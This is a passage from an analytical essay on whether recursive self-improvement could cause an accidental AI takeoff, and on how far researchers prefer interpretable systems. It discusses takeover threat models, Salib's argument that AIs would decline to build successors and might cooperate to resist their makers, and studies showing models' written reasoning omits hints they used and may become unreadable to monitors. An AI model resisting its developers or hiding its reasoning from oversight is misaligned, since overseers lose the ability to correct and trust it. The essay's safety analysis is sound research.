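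So far the sceptics have been right that weaker versions would come first, and there have been many of them. But testing has not removed the surprises. Conitzer notes that leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he is not sure that anyone clearly anticipated them. The argument makes it much less likely that a takeoff could start from nothing in an afternoon, but it does much less to rule out an unintended one, since people can watch every step of a process and still not want the result.

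### Improvement spread over many systems

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who wrote the machine learning library Keras, argued that intelligence is not a property of a brain or a program by itself. An octopus's intelligence suits its body, and Chollet questioned whether a newborn human brain would last more than a few days in that body at the bottom of the sea. He argued that most of what a modern person can do comes from outside the brain, from language, books, tools and other people. A program that rewrote its own code would improve only one part of a larger system, and the other parts would hold it back. Chollet also expected diminishing returns.

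This counts against a takeoff by an AI system cut off from the outside world, but much less against one by a present-day language model. Training has already given the model an enormous amount of what people have written, and its makers then connect it to search engines and programming tools. Such a model therefore starts with most of the environment Chollet describes. And if civilisation is what really improves, AI systems that write software and run experiments are improving their environment as well as themselves, which is close to scenario C.

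In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a Future of Humanity Institute report, Eric Drexler (2019) gives a different reason to doubt that a single self-improving machine would drive a takeoff. He pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded job such as translating or designing a part. Some of these services develop new ones, with people setting the aims, so no system needs to modify itself.

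Drexler argues that a technique that lets a program improve its own design will also improve other programs, and that developers have every reason to use it for that first. By the time someone could build a strongly self-modifying agent, the world would already have AI services of comparable or greater ability. Such agents would "lose their instrumental value" just as they became easier to make. He thinks that people can control an opaque component by limiting the information and resources that reach it, so he does not require every component to be transparent.

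Drexler's argument is a good one about what people would choose to build, but if training produced a self-improving system as a side effect, its lack of commercial value would not prevent it from existing. Drexler leaves room for this, since he lists the conditions for avoiding unplanned agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study. His argument does weaken the idea that a self-improving system would appear in a world with nothing else like it.

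Drexler's argument is also no reason to worry less about scenario C. He considers automating research and development the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and he thinks the explosion could happen without a central agent and without human oversight slowing it down.

### A system opaque to itself

The argument from self-opacity seems to have no well-known defender, though it follows almost directly from the first premise of the case for accidental takeoff. If a network's makers cannot explain how its weights produce its behaviour, the network probably cannot either, just as having a brain does not tell a person how their neurons work. A language model does not normally receive its own weights as input, and if it did, it would be no better than its engineers at interpreting several hundred billion numbers.

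A system in that position would have to form hypotheses and run experiments to improve itself, and many of those experiments would fail, as they do for human researchers. It could not just find the code that makes it intelligent and rewrite it. This weakens one of the oldest reasons for expecting self-improvement to be fast, which was that a program can rewrite software more easily than a person can change a brain.

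Amodei supposed in 2013 that an AI with an opaque vision module could come to understand the module and its limits, and build others like it. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, leaves open several possibilities, including that AIs might become clever enough to edit their own "mess of weights", or that one might work out how to make a different AI that can understand itself. Neither of these is absurd, but both assume that someone or something solves the interpretability problem first.

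A simpler reply is that a system can train a successor without understanding it. People already train networks they cannot read, using code that is short and clear compared with the result. Conitzer, working as an ordinary user, gave an AI a single instruction to train as large a language model as it could in its computing environment, and it trained a small one from scratch without further help. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several kinds, apparently with some success. The small model was far less capable than the AI that trained it. Conitzer attributes this largely to his limited computing power and notes that AI companies have far more.

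His experiment shows that an AI can carry out the steps, but not that it can think of ideas that would make its successor better than itself. He adds that researchers sometimes find a good idea just by trying many things, which an AI can also do.

Self-opacity therefore slows self-improvement but does not prevent it. If a system can improve only by training successors, each generation takes as long as a training run and uses a great deal of computing power, which somebody has to pay for. That makes the most dramatic version of scenario A, in which a system rewrites itself over a weekend without anyone noticing, considerably harder to believe. This argument is weaker for a system that keeps updating its own weights as it works, like the one in Branwen's story, because it would not have to start each generation from scratch, though it still could not read what it was changing.

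### Distrust of successors

A system that trains a successor it does not understand is in the same position as the people who trained it, so if they have reason to worry about losing control, it may too. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, developed this argument using an economic model of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

Gans models a "jungle" in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. Human strengths range from 0 to 1, and the AI starts at 0. Gaining strength uses up resources, but it also lets the AI take more of them. If each extra unit of strength brings in more resources than it uses up, the AI keeps gaining strength until it matches the strongest human and ends up with everything, which is the disaster Gans set out to examine.

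He also assumed that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes a specialist in gaining power. Such a specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its resources as well. The paperclip AI therefore leaves the specialist switched off, because switching it on would mean no paperclips instead of some. Ordering the specialist to hand over its gains would not help, because the specialist could never be certain that it had gained enough and would keep back resources to gain more.

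Gans's model is incomplete as an argument against takeoff because it prevents a seizure of power but allows the research that drives a takeoff. In the model, the paperclip AI switches on research AIs because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. Gans also concedes that his result fails for an integrated AI that can learn without changing its original goals, and he writes that his paper cannot answer whether such an AI is possible.

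Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, drops both assumptions in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He thinks that an AI would face the same alignment problem that people face however it improved itself, even by changing its own code. Suppose a paperclip AI copies its objective exactly into a more capable successor. If the objective credits each AI only for the clips it makes itself, the two now compete, and the successor can make more clips by getting rid of the original. Salib says that his talk of what an AI fears or wants can be read as metaphor, because his argument only requires the AI to act as if it had those fears and wants.

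Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning what it creates. An AI that can improve itself but does not recognise the risk will go ahead. One that recognises the risk but cannot yet solve alignment will stop. Once it can solve alignment, it may continue safely, at least from its own point of view. Salib considers the order that leads an AI to stop much more likely, because people of ordinary intelligence can see the danger although nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at about human level if the choice is left to the AIs.

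Salib chose the right question, but the accidental version of scenario A follows the dangerous order. Training produces a procedure for improvement, which then starts to run on the system itself without any decision to do so. In Branwen's story, the gains begin to compound before the system has a concept of itself, so it cannot yet hesitate. Salib's argument would apply later, if the system reached roughly human understanding and recognised what was happening. Even then, it might consider faster hardware safe, since that requires no successor.

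Opacity gives a thoughtful system a reason to stop, but it may also prevent a less thoughtful one from noticing that it should. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Salib doubted that an AI could foresee a change in its own values and stop just in time unless it had solved interpretability. After the change, the new version would want to keep its new goals.

Some theoretical work examines how such changes accumulate. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) studies idealised agents that choose their own modifications. If the agent only lacks knowledge, its future versions stay aligned with its original goals, but if it chooses imperfectly, alignment can deteriorate exponentially. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes further work on how an agent might justify trusting a successor that it cannot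 fully simulate. The survey treats as an open question how far such results apply to improvement by language models, whose methods may change along the way.

Conitzer's experiment is a weak test of Salib's prediction. The AI seemed to him excited to improve the small model, but that model was no threat to it and, more importantly, the AI was doing what he had asked. In *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor accepts that an AI might be unable to make a successor that shares its values, but argues that this would not prevent the improvement, because makers will have their AIs do it if the AIs become able to. A company that found its research assistant reluctant would probably treat the reluctance as a fault and train it away. Salib expects AIs to be good at cooperating to resist improvement, but that requires a degree of independence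 that their makers are trying to prevent.

### The research effort as a whole

Self-opacity, the uselessness of self-modifying agents and distrust of successors are reasons a single system might fail or decline to improve itself. In scenario C, people and their tools make the improvements. Engineers don't need to understand their own brains to do this, and they already train successors to systems whose inner workings they can't read. Scenario C consists of weaker versions followed by slightly stronger ones, so the fact that weaker versions come first does little to make it implausible.

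What might stop it is a decision by the people in charge, and Conitzer asks when they would make one. He does not claim that an AI would hesitate to build a better AI. His subject is whether a company or a country would start the process when a rival faces the same choice. In one version of his model, starting brings a benefit of 1 to whoever starts and does damage r to both sides, and two such processes are no more dangerous than one. With r at 1.5, the results are as follows:

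| | The other side starts | The other side does not start |
|---|---|---|
| You start | You −0.5, other −0.5 | You −0.5, other −1.5 |
| You do not start | You −1.5, other −0.5 | You 0, other 0 |

Each side does best by copying the other, so neither gains by starting first or by stopping alone. If the damage from two processes adds up instead, starting is a mistake whatever the other side does. Conitzer compares the situation to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. They would be mad to begin lighting large candles, but they have always lit tiny ones. When the shops sell only large ones, each still expects the other to light candles as usual. He can think of no better explanation for how anyone would end up in the bad outcome than that they got there gradually.

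The model treats starting as pressing a button, which Conitzer calls mostly a convenient abstraction. In October 2026, at an event run by the safety organisation FAR.AI, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The members soon found they had to settle what counted as recursive self-improvement. One candidate was a process in which AI does some of the steps and people do the rest, making the whole much faster. Conitzer thinks this already seems to be happening. He writes that there may never be a sharp decision to start unless people create one by agreeing on a red line.

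## Do machine learning researchers choose systems they can understand?

People can build capable systems that they don't understand, but they might not want to. If machine learning researchers strongly preferred systems they could understand, opaque ones would be rare, and a laboratory would have to go against the habits of its field to build the kind of network scenario A requires. The participants in the 2013 conversation disagreed about whether researchers have this preference and whether it affects what they build.

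### The dispute in 2013

In MIRI's transcript, Amodei calls transparency the "linchpin point" of the debate. Karnofsky divides it into the questions of how hard it would be to make an AI's workings visible and how interested people would be in doing so by default.

Yudkowsky accepted that if transparency were easy enough, nobody would need to push for it, because programs are easier to write when you understand them. But he didn't find the history of AI very encouraging. He said researchers first find an algorithm that works and then try to understand how it works. They put in more effort if that is easy, but if it is hard they give up and use the algorithm anyway.

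Steinhardt thought that getting a system to work and understanding it were interleaved. Researchers have to debug a system to get it working at all, which requires seeing some of what goes on inside, and bigger systems increase the need for tools that show this. Yudkowsky replied that the main pressure was still towards performance, and that the wish to understand was mostly a wish to debug. Steinhardt agreed. Their positions had moved closer, but the view they shared is not very reassuring, because debugging stops when the program works. An engineer who finds out why a translation network keeps dropping the word "not" does not need to know how it handles the rest of the sentence.

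They also argued about decision trees, which are flow charts of questions that end in a prediction. Yudkowsky said that a person can read a single tree, but that the more accurate methods combine many trees, and people need new tools to see what the combination is doing. Steinhardt doubted that combining trees made them much less transparent, because each question in a single tree may already concern an arbitrary mixture of measurements, and reading the question doesn't tell anyone what the mixture means.

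Yudkowsky's other example was a bank's neural network for approving loans. Bostrom had once asked him for a present-day problem in machine ethics, and he had suggested that such a network might reject people with typically black names. Even if the bank had forbidden it to use race, it could use something correlated with race. He believed that something very similar had since happened. The builders had not made it a priority to let people see the network's criteria, so nobody could notice.

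Yudkowsky wrongly thought that the old enthusiasm for neural networks that nobody understood had faded. When Steinhardt mentioned that such networks were still around, Yudkowsky answered, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky tried to make an exception for deep belief networks, a newer variety whose internal categories people could inspect, but Steinhardt called them new branding for the same thing. Researchers were in fact adopting an opaque method because it had started to outperform the alternatives, which supports Yudkowsky's general claim.

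Amodei was more hopeful. He said that if researchers cared more about transparency than they had 20 or 30 years earlier, the gap between current practice and what safety required did not look so wide. Yudkowsky compared it to the gap between ordinary charities and charities designed first to be transparent to GiveWell and only second to be effective. Amodei pointed out that some charities manage this. Yudkowsky still called the gap huge, and did not think more effort would close it unless AI turned out to be a problem where transparency is easy.

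### What researchers say they value

No published survey seems to have asked machine learning researchers directly whether they prefer interpretable designs in their own work, though several have asked related questions.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people with papers at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. They wrote to 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the survey. Of these, 68 per cent said that AI safety should have a higher priority. The figure was 47 per cent in a similar survey in 2016, which defined safety differently. The 2019 definition covered work to make systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Interpretability might serve all of those aims, but so might more testing, so a respondent could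 strongly favour safety without wanting to study how a network works internally.

The same survey also covered openness, which people easily confuse with interpretability. Of the researchers surveyed, 84 per cent said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 per cent said that they must always share the trained model. A description of the methods lets other people repeat the training, but the resulting network is still opaque.

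A much larger survey came from University College London. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report on 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. They had invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online, and about 7.6 per cent responded, so people with an interest in such questions are probably overrepresented. Respondents chose among four statements about how AI systems make decisions:

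- Accuracy matters more than an explanation.
- In some circumstances people should get an explanation, even at a cost in accuracy.
- People should always get an explanation, even if that makes every decision less accurate.
- Humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them.

The statements came from the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), for which 4,010 British adults answered the same question in late 2022. Only 10 per cent put accuracy first. The other three statements, in the order above, drew 26, 22 and 31 per cent. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) lists among the survey's main findings that researchers cared less about explanation on average.

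Part of the difference may come from age. In the British survey, people aged 18 to 24 were least likely to choose the statement that humans should always decide, while it was the most popular choice among those aged 45 and over. AI researchers are probably younger than British adults in general. The researchers were also surveyed worldwide and the public only in Britain, although O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences when they looked at their British respondents separately.

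The bigger difficulty is that the question was about explaining decisions to the people they affect. A researcher might think patients should get the most accurate diagnosis, explained or not, and still badly want to know how the diagnostic network works. Another might want every decision explained but be satisfied with a few plausible sentences that have little to do with the network's actual calculation.

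The same respondents also wrote down what worried them most about AI. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading and sorting the 3,718 answers. Opacity came up in 3.8 per cent of them, or about 140. One researcher complained of AI systems "that they are almost always blackboxes", and that the field lacks a strong theory of what happens inside them. Another 1.6 per cent doubted whether even the experts understand AI. Nearly a quarter of the answers were about what people do with AI after it is released, such as deliberately misusing it or trusting it blindly. Researchers who named a different top worry may still be troubled by opacity, but the answers suggest that few regard it as the main problem with their field.

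O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, in which 77 per cent prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing artificial general intelligence directly. This result clearly shows their priorities, but it leaves open whether an acceptable system has to be one that people can understand.

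People who build AI systems for practical use seem to have the priorities that Yudkowsky and Steinhardt described. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice*, they concentrate on accuracy and debugging, have little motivation or incentive to pursue transparency, and have little confidence in the existing tools for explaining what a system does. Weak demand for transparency may therefore partly be a reaction to poor tools, and builders might put more effort into explaining their systems if the tools were better.

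### What they publish and what wins

Surveys record opinions, so it helps to look at what researchers do. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied how researchers justify their work to one another. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes how they read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of 100 of the most highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by the values they presented as desirable. Two people annotated 40 per cent of the papers. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is respectable for a task that involves this much judgment.

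Performance was the most common value. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) gives its share as 87 per cent of the papers, citing the 2021 version of the study, and also lists interpretability among the most common values. The interpretability finding does not clearly count against Yudkowsky, because the category in that version was more exactly the understanding that researchers gain, which can mean several things. A proof that a training method will settle on an answer, or an experiment that shows which part of the method matters most, adds to researchers' understanding of the method without showing what a particular trained network has learned.

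Yudkowsky drew the same distinction in 2013 between theoretical justification and transparent internals. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) also illustrates it. For that study, three researchers read 100 abstracts and identified ten popular values, including performance, novelty, efficiency and simplicity. Another is understanding, which they define as understanding a phenomenon and grounding work in theory. None of the ten is specifically about being able to understand a finished system's internals.

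The values stated in a paper's introduction are partly advertising, because researchers write what they expect reviewers to reward. Highly cited papers are the ones that succeeded at this, so their introductions show what the field rewards, whatever its members privately want. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* describes a feedback loop in which papers that report better performance attract followers, who then work on performance too. It adds that better performance has often meant training a larger model, and a larger model is usually harder to understand.

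Competition results also suggest that researchers will adopt systems they don't understand if those systems perform better. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network with about 60 million weights in the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. The right label was missing from the network's first five guesses for 15.3 per cent of images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Although nobody could explain how the winning network recognised a dog, most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years.

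On data in tables, the winners were more often large collections of decision trees. Chen and Guestrin (2016), who wrote XGBoost, a popular program for building these collections, counted 29 winning entries that the competition site Kaggle described on its blog in 2015. Seventeen used XGBoost and eleven used deep neural networks, with some using both. Yudkowsky and Steinhardt argued about this kind of combined trees, and an entry may contain thousands of trees.

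Companies might be more careful than contestants, since they have to keep using the systems they install, but Google moved to a translation system that was harder to understand. Google Translate used to rely on large tables of phrases and their likely translations, in which an engineer could look up where an odd phrase had come from. In 2016 Google began to replace the tables with a neural network, in which such phrases were much harder to trace. Google's engineers reported that the network made about 60 per cent fewer errors, according to people who compared the translations side by side.

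Netflix turned down a complicated system, but not because it was hard to understand. In 2009 it awarded a million-dollar prize for a method of predicting film ratings that blended hundreds of models, and it never put the full blend into use. Its engineers explained in 2012 that the gain in accuracy did not justify the work of installing it. They did keep two components from an earlier round of the contest, one of which was a kind of neural network.

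In lending, by contrast, many banks still use points tables, and American law requires lenders to state the specific reasons when they turn someone down. Legislators imposed this preference for interpretable systems and set penalties for lenders that don't comply.

### Does understanding cost accuracy?

Researchers who use opaque systems often say they have no choice because the ones they can understand perform worse. The statistician Leo Breiman argued this forcefully in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). Statisticians in the first culture, which he thought included 98 per cent of them, assume a simple process that could have produced the data and then estimate its details. Those in the second treat the process as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well on new cases. Breiman, who had worked as a consultant, belonged to the second culture. He thought the first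 had led his colleagues to draw confident conclusions that applied to their models but not to the world.

Breiman gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, his own invention, in which many trees vote, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He thought this pattern was general, and that anyone who has to choose should aim for accuracy first and then try to find out why the method works. Yudkowsky said AI researchers work in the same order, but unlike Breiman, he wasn't recommending it. People who build models to explain something, as many scientists of the mind and brain do, have reason to choose differently.

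Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes the pattern. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that simple and complicated methods often do about equally well on properly prepared data with meaningful columns, such as a person's age and number of previous offences. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Rudin and her colleagues used a computer to find a short list of rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

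She also objects to the common practice of keeping the opaque system and adding a second program to explain it. If the explanation always matched what the system does, it could replace the system. Otherwise, the explanation is sometimes wrong, and the user cannot tell when.

Her general reason for expecting simple models to exist comes from Breiman, who had noticed that very different models often fit the same data almost equally well. If a researcher has 30 measurements and wants to predict something from five of them, there are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations will have nearly the same error. Each implies that a different set of measurements matters. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Akira Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime.

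Later work made the idea exact. Let L(f) be the error of a model f, and let f* be the best model of some large class. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class that is nearly as good as the best:

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is the extra error that somebody is willing to accept. If the best model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and ε is 1 per cent, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 11 per cent of the time. Breiman took the size of such sets as a warning against believing the account that any one model gives. Rudin takes it as good news, because a large set is likely to contain at least one model that people can read.

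The strength of the argument depends on what share of models are in the Rashomon set. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of all models in the class are in the set, that the class includes 1,000 simple models, and that simple models are as likely as any others to be in the set. The chance that none of the 1,000 is in the set is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, so a good simple model almost certainly exists. If only one model in a billion is in the set, the chance that any of the 1,000 is in it falls to about one in a million. The argument therefore works when the problem is easy enough, or the data noisy enough, that many models do about equally well. Predicting who will be arrested is one such problem, since nobody can do it very accurately.

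A list of four rules cannot match a model that predicts the next word of any text in any language, because such a model has to contain enough information to name the capital of every country, translate from Finnish and repair a faulty program. The inputs to language and image models are also harder to interpret than a column for age in a table. A single pixel or a fragment of a word means almost nothing out of context, so the network has to form its own concepts, which need not be ones that people would recognise. Rudin has helped to design image networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of it with stored parts of other birds, so that a person can check the comparison. These networks distinguish bird species well, but nobody has a comparable method for a general language model.

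This does not prove that an interpretable model of that ability is impossible. People can find their way around an enormous library because someone put the books in order. But training is an efficient way to search for a network that performs well, and nobody knows an efficient way to search for one that performs well and is also organized so that people can understand it. Rudin acknowledges that even her small models take more effort and expertise to construct, and that companies can make money from models they keep secret.

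Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, trained small language models with nearly all of their weights forced to zero, so that each part was connected to only a few others. They could then trace how a model did certain simple jobs, such as closing a quotation in a computer program with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuits for these jobs were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of equal ability. At that ratio, if an ordinary training run cost $100 million, the understandable equivalent would cost at least $10 billion. That price may fall, but at present it is far more than anyone with only a mild preference for understandable systems would pay.

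### Reading networks after training

Laboratories have mostly followed Breiman's order, training an opaque network first and studying it afterwards. Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) is the best-known plea for more of this study. He wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that AI developers don't understand how their own creations work, and that this alarm is justified. He set Anthropic the goal of developing interpretability methods that reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and compared such methods to a brain scan. He also thought that extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so the methods could come too late. He called it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

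Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is a good test of how much a stated preference for understandable systems affects what gets built. It puts more resources into interpretability than most of its competitors, and Amodei, its chief executive, considers ignorance of how models work unacceptable. Yet it continues to train larger opaque models because it expects its competitors to do so regardless. Amodei proposed speeding up interpretability research, but not delaying development until the models could be understood. He also proposed slowing China down with chip export controls, so that democracies would have enough of a lead to use some of it for understanding their models.

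The research has made real progress. A single unit in a network usually responds to many unrelated things, so studying units one by one is not much help. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first network's activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Many of these items, called features, correspond to things people recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. If researchers artificially turn up that feature, the model brings the bridge into almost every conversation, which shows that the feature affects behaviour and does not merely accompany it. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would make the list at most about 3 per cent complete.

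Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces how features in a language model act on one another. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas, which then led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out its last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

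That last result shows that a system's account of itself may not describe how it works. The researchers also wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. In the same month, a team at Google DeepMind found that a much simpler method was better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and decided to put less effort into the autoencoders.

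Before answering a hard question, many modern language models write out a long piece of reasoning, known as a chain of thought. This is easier to read than the models' weights, and people or other programs can check it for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by more than 40 researchers from rival companies, universities and government bodies, asked developers to protect this opportunity, which it called fragile. Models reason in readable language because they learned from human writing. Further training that rewards only correct answers does not encourage them to keep doing so, and future models might reason in numbers that nobody can read. The paper asked developers to measure how readable the reasoning is and to consider the result when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

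Readable reasoning is not always an accurate record. In another 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic put hints to the answers in test questions and examined the cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent. Still, a partial record is better than none, and keeping it requires giving up far less than training a sparse model does, so if researchers' preference for systems they can understand constrains any of their choices, it should constrain this one. OpenAI has since reported that the written reasoning became less readable in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. The company measured and published the decline, in line with the joint appeal, and released the model.

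### How much the preference constrains

The sceptics of 2013 were right that researchers want to understand their systems. Researchers fund interpretability teams, sign appeals and complain about black boxes. But they mostly choose a readable system only when it performs about as well as an opaque one and costs about as much, as with Rudin's rule list. When an opaque system was clearly better, they have nearly always chosen it. Yudkowsky's description, in which people look for what works and use it even if they cannot explain it, fits the years since 2013 much better than it fitted his own picture of the field at the time.

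Steinhardt's point about debugging explains why opaque systems are less mysterious than they could be. Their makers can usually find the cause of a particular failure if they notice it and have enough reason to investigate. But an accidental takeoff, as in scenario A, would begin with something going unexpectedly well. A network that had picked up a better way of learning would get a good score, and few people would investigate why.

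Most survey respondents also do not decide how the largest models are built. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and a majority of all respondents thought that industry has too much influence over AI research priorities. Even if every respondent insisted on interpretable designs, the leading companies could continue as before.

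Legal liability might influence which systems developers choose more than researchers' own preferences do. Two thirds of the same respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for what those systems do. If legislators made that a rule, AI companies would have a reason to understand their models, much as American lenders have a reason to understand their loan decisions. But a lender can meet its obligation by going back to a points table, while a company that sells a general language model has no comparable alternative.

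## What cognitive scientists and neuroscientists want from their models

Engineers can sell a translation network that nobody understands, but cognitive scientists are supposed to explain how people learn, remember and decide, and neuroscientists are supposed to explain how nervous systems make this possible. One would therefore expect these scientists to reject opaque designs much more firmly than machine learning researchers, who mostly use whatever performs best.

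The preferences of cognitive scientists and neuroscientists matter here because the human brain is the only undisputed example of general intelligence, and imitating it is one possible route to general AI. If the people who know most about brains refused to build anything they couldn't explain, that route would be less likely to end in an accidental takeoff. No published survey seems to have asked either field about a preference for models they can explain, so the evidence is what researchers argue and do. An informal internet poll of computational neuroscientists found only that they build models for many different reasons. Thompson's *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* attributes much of the controversy over neural networks as models of the brain to disagreement about what counts as scientific progress.

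### Marr's three levels

The British neuroscientist David Marr gave both fields their usual standard for an explanation. His 1982 book *Vision* separates three levels at which someone can understand an information-processing machine, using a cash register as an example. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why. A register adds prices, and addition is the right operation because the total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the till. The algorithmic level concerns the steps, such as adding the right-hand digits first and carrying the one. The implementation level concerns the physical parts, which may be toothed wheels or transistors.

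The people who build an opaque network don't know its middle level, the algorithm. They know the lowest level exactly, since they can print out every weight, and they know something about the top level because they chose the training objective. Anthropic's researchers found the algorithm for one small task when they traced how a language model adds 36 and 59, but nobody has done this for most of what such a model can do.

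### Structure that people write and structure that emerges

Cognitive scientists disagree about which level of explanation to start from. In 2010 *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published two papers on opposite sides. Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater and colleagues wanted to start at the top, by asking what problem a learner has to solve. They would then describe an ideal solution using probability theory and explicit structures such as family trees, grammars and maps of cause and effect.

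Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum's 2007 work on how children learn words is a good example of this approach. Suppose somebody points at a Dalmatian and says a new word, which could mean either "Dalmatian" or "dog". If the child's world contains 10 Dalmatians and 100 dogs, the chance of picking out that particular animal is 1 in 10 on the first meaning and 1 in 100 on the second. After n examples, all of them Dalmatians, the odds in favour of the narrow meaning are

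new odds = old odds × (100/10)ⁿ

One example multiplies the odds by 10 and three multiply them by 1,000. A child who at first strongly expects the word to mean "dog" should therefore change their mind after three Dalmatians. The children in the study did tend towards the narrower meaning, and anyone who can follow the formula can see why.

James McClelland, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues took the other side. They thought trees and grammars were at best rough summaries of something messier, and they preferred neural networks in which structure emerges from learning. One such network learned simple facts, such as that a canary can fly. During training it learned to separate plants from animals, then birds from fish, and then one bird from another, although nobody had given it a family tree. Children's ideas about living things seem to develop in a similar order.

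McClelland's side didn't mind knowledge being stored in weights that nobody wrote. But they wanted to explain why learning takes the course it does, and they worked with networks small enough to analyse. Both sides wanted more from a model than good predictions.

In 2017, Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman extended the case for explicit structure to AI in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They compared people with a DeepMind network that had learned to play Atari games. The network practised each game for about 924 hours and a professional player for about two, yet on Frostbite the network scored less than a tenth as much as the player. They thought the network lacked things people have, including an early grasp of objects and other minds, and the habit of building new ideas from familiar parts.

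Lake's program for recognising handwritten characters represented each character as a short procedure for drawing it, stroke by stroke. After seeing a new character once, the program picked out another example of it from 20 candidates with an error rate of 3.3 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for people. A person can read the drawing procedure, so general AI built this way might be at least partly interpretable.

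The plan has turned out to be unnecessary for much of what Lake and his co-authors wanted. Language models now pick up new tasks from a few examples, and nobody built drawing procedures or an understanding of other minds into them. In 2023 Lake and Marco Baroni trained an ordinary network on a long series of small invented languages and found that it combined new words about as systematically as people do. Lake had argued for structure because he expected it to work, and he used a less readable method when that worked too.

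### Centaur

Cognitive scientists faced a harder choice between prediction and explanation in 2025, when an opaque model called Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than nearly all the theories meant to explain it. To build Centaur, Binz, Akata and colleagues rewrote 160 psychological experiments as plain text (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). The experiments covered 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, in tasks such as memorising lists and playing slot machines. The team then further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, to predict what each person chose next. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small additional set, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total.

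The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its average value of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a participant actually made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, the specialised psychological models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. Centaur therefore typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the psychological models. Centaur beat the psychological models in all but one experiment.

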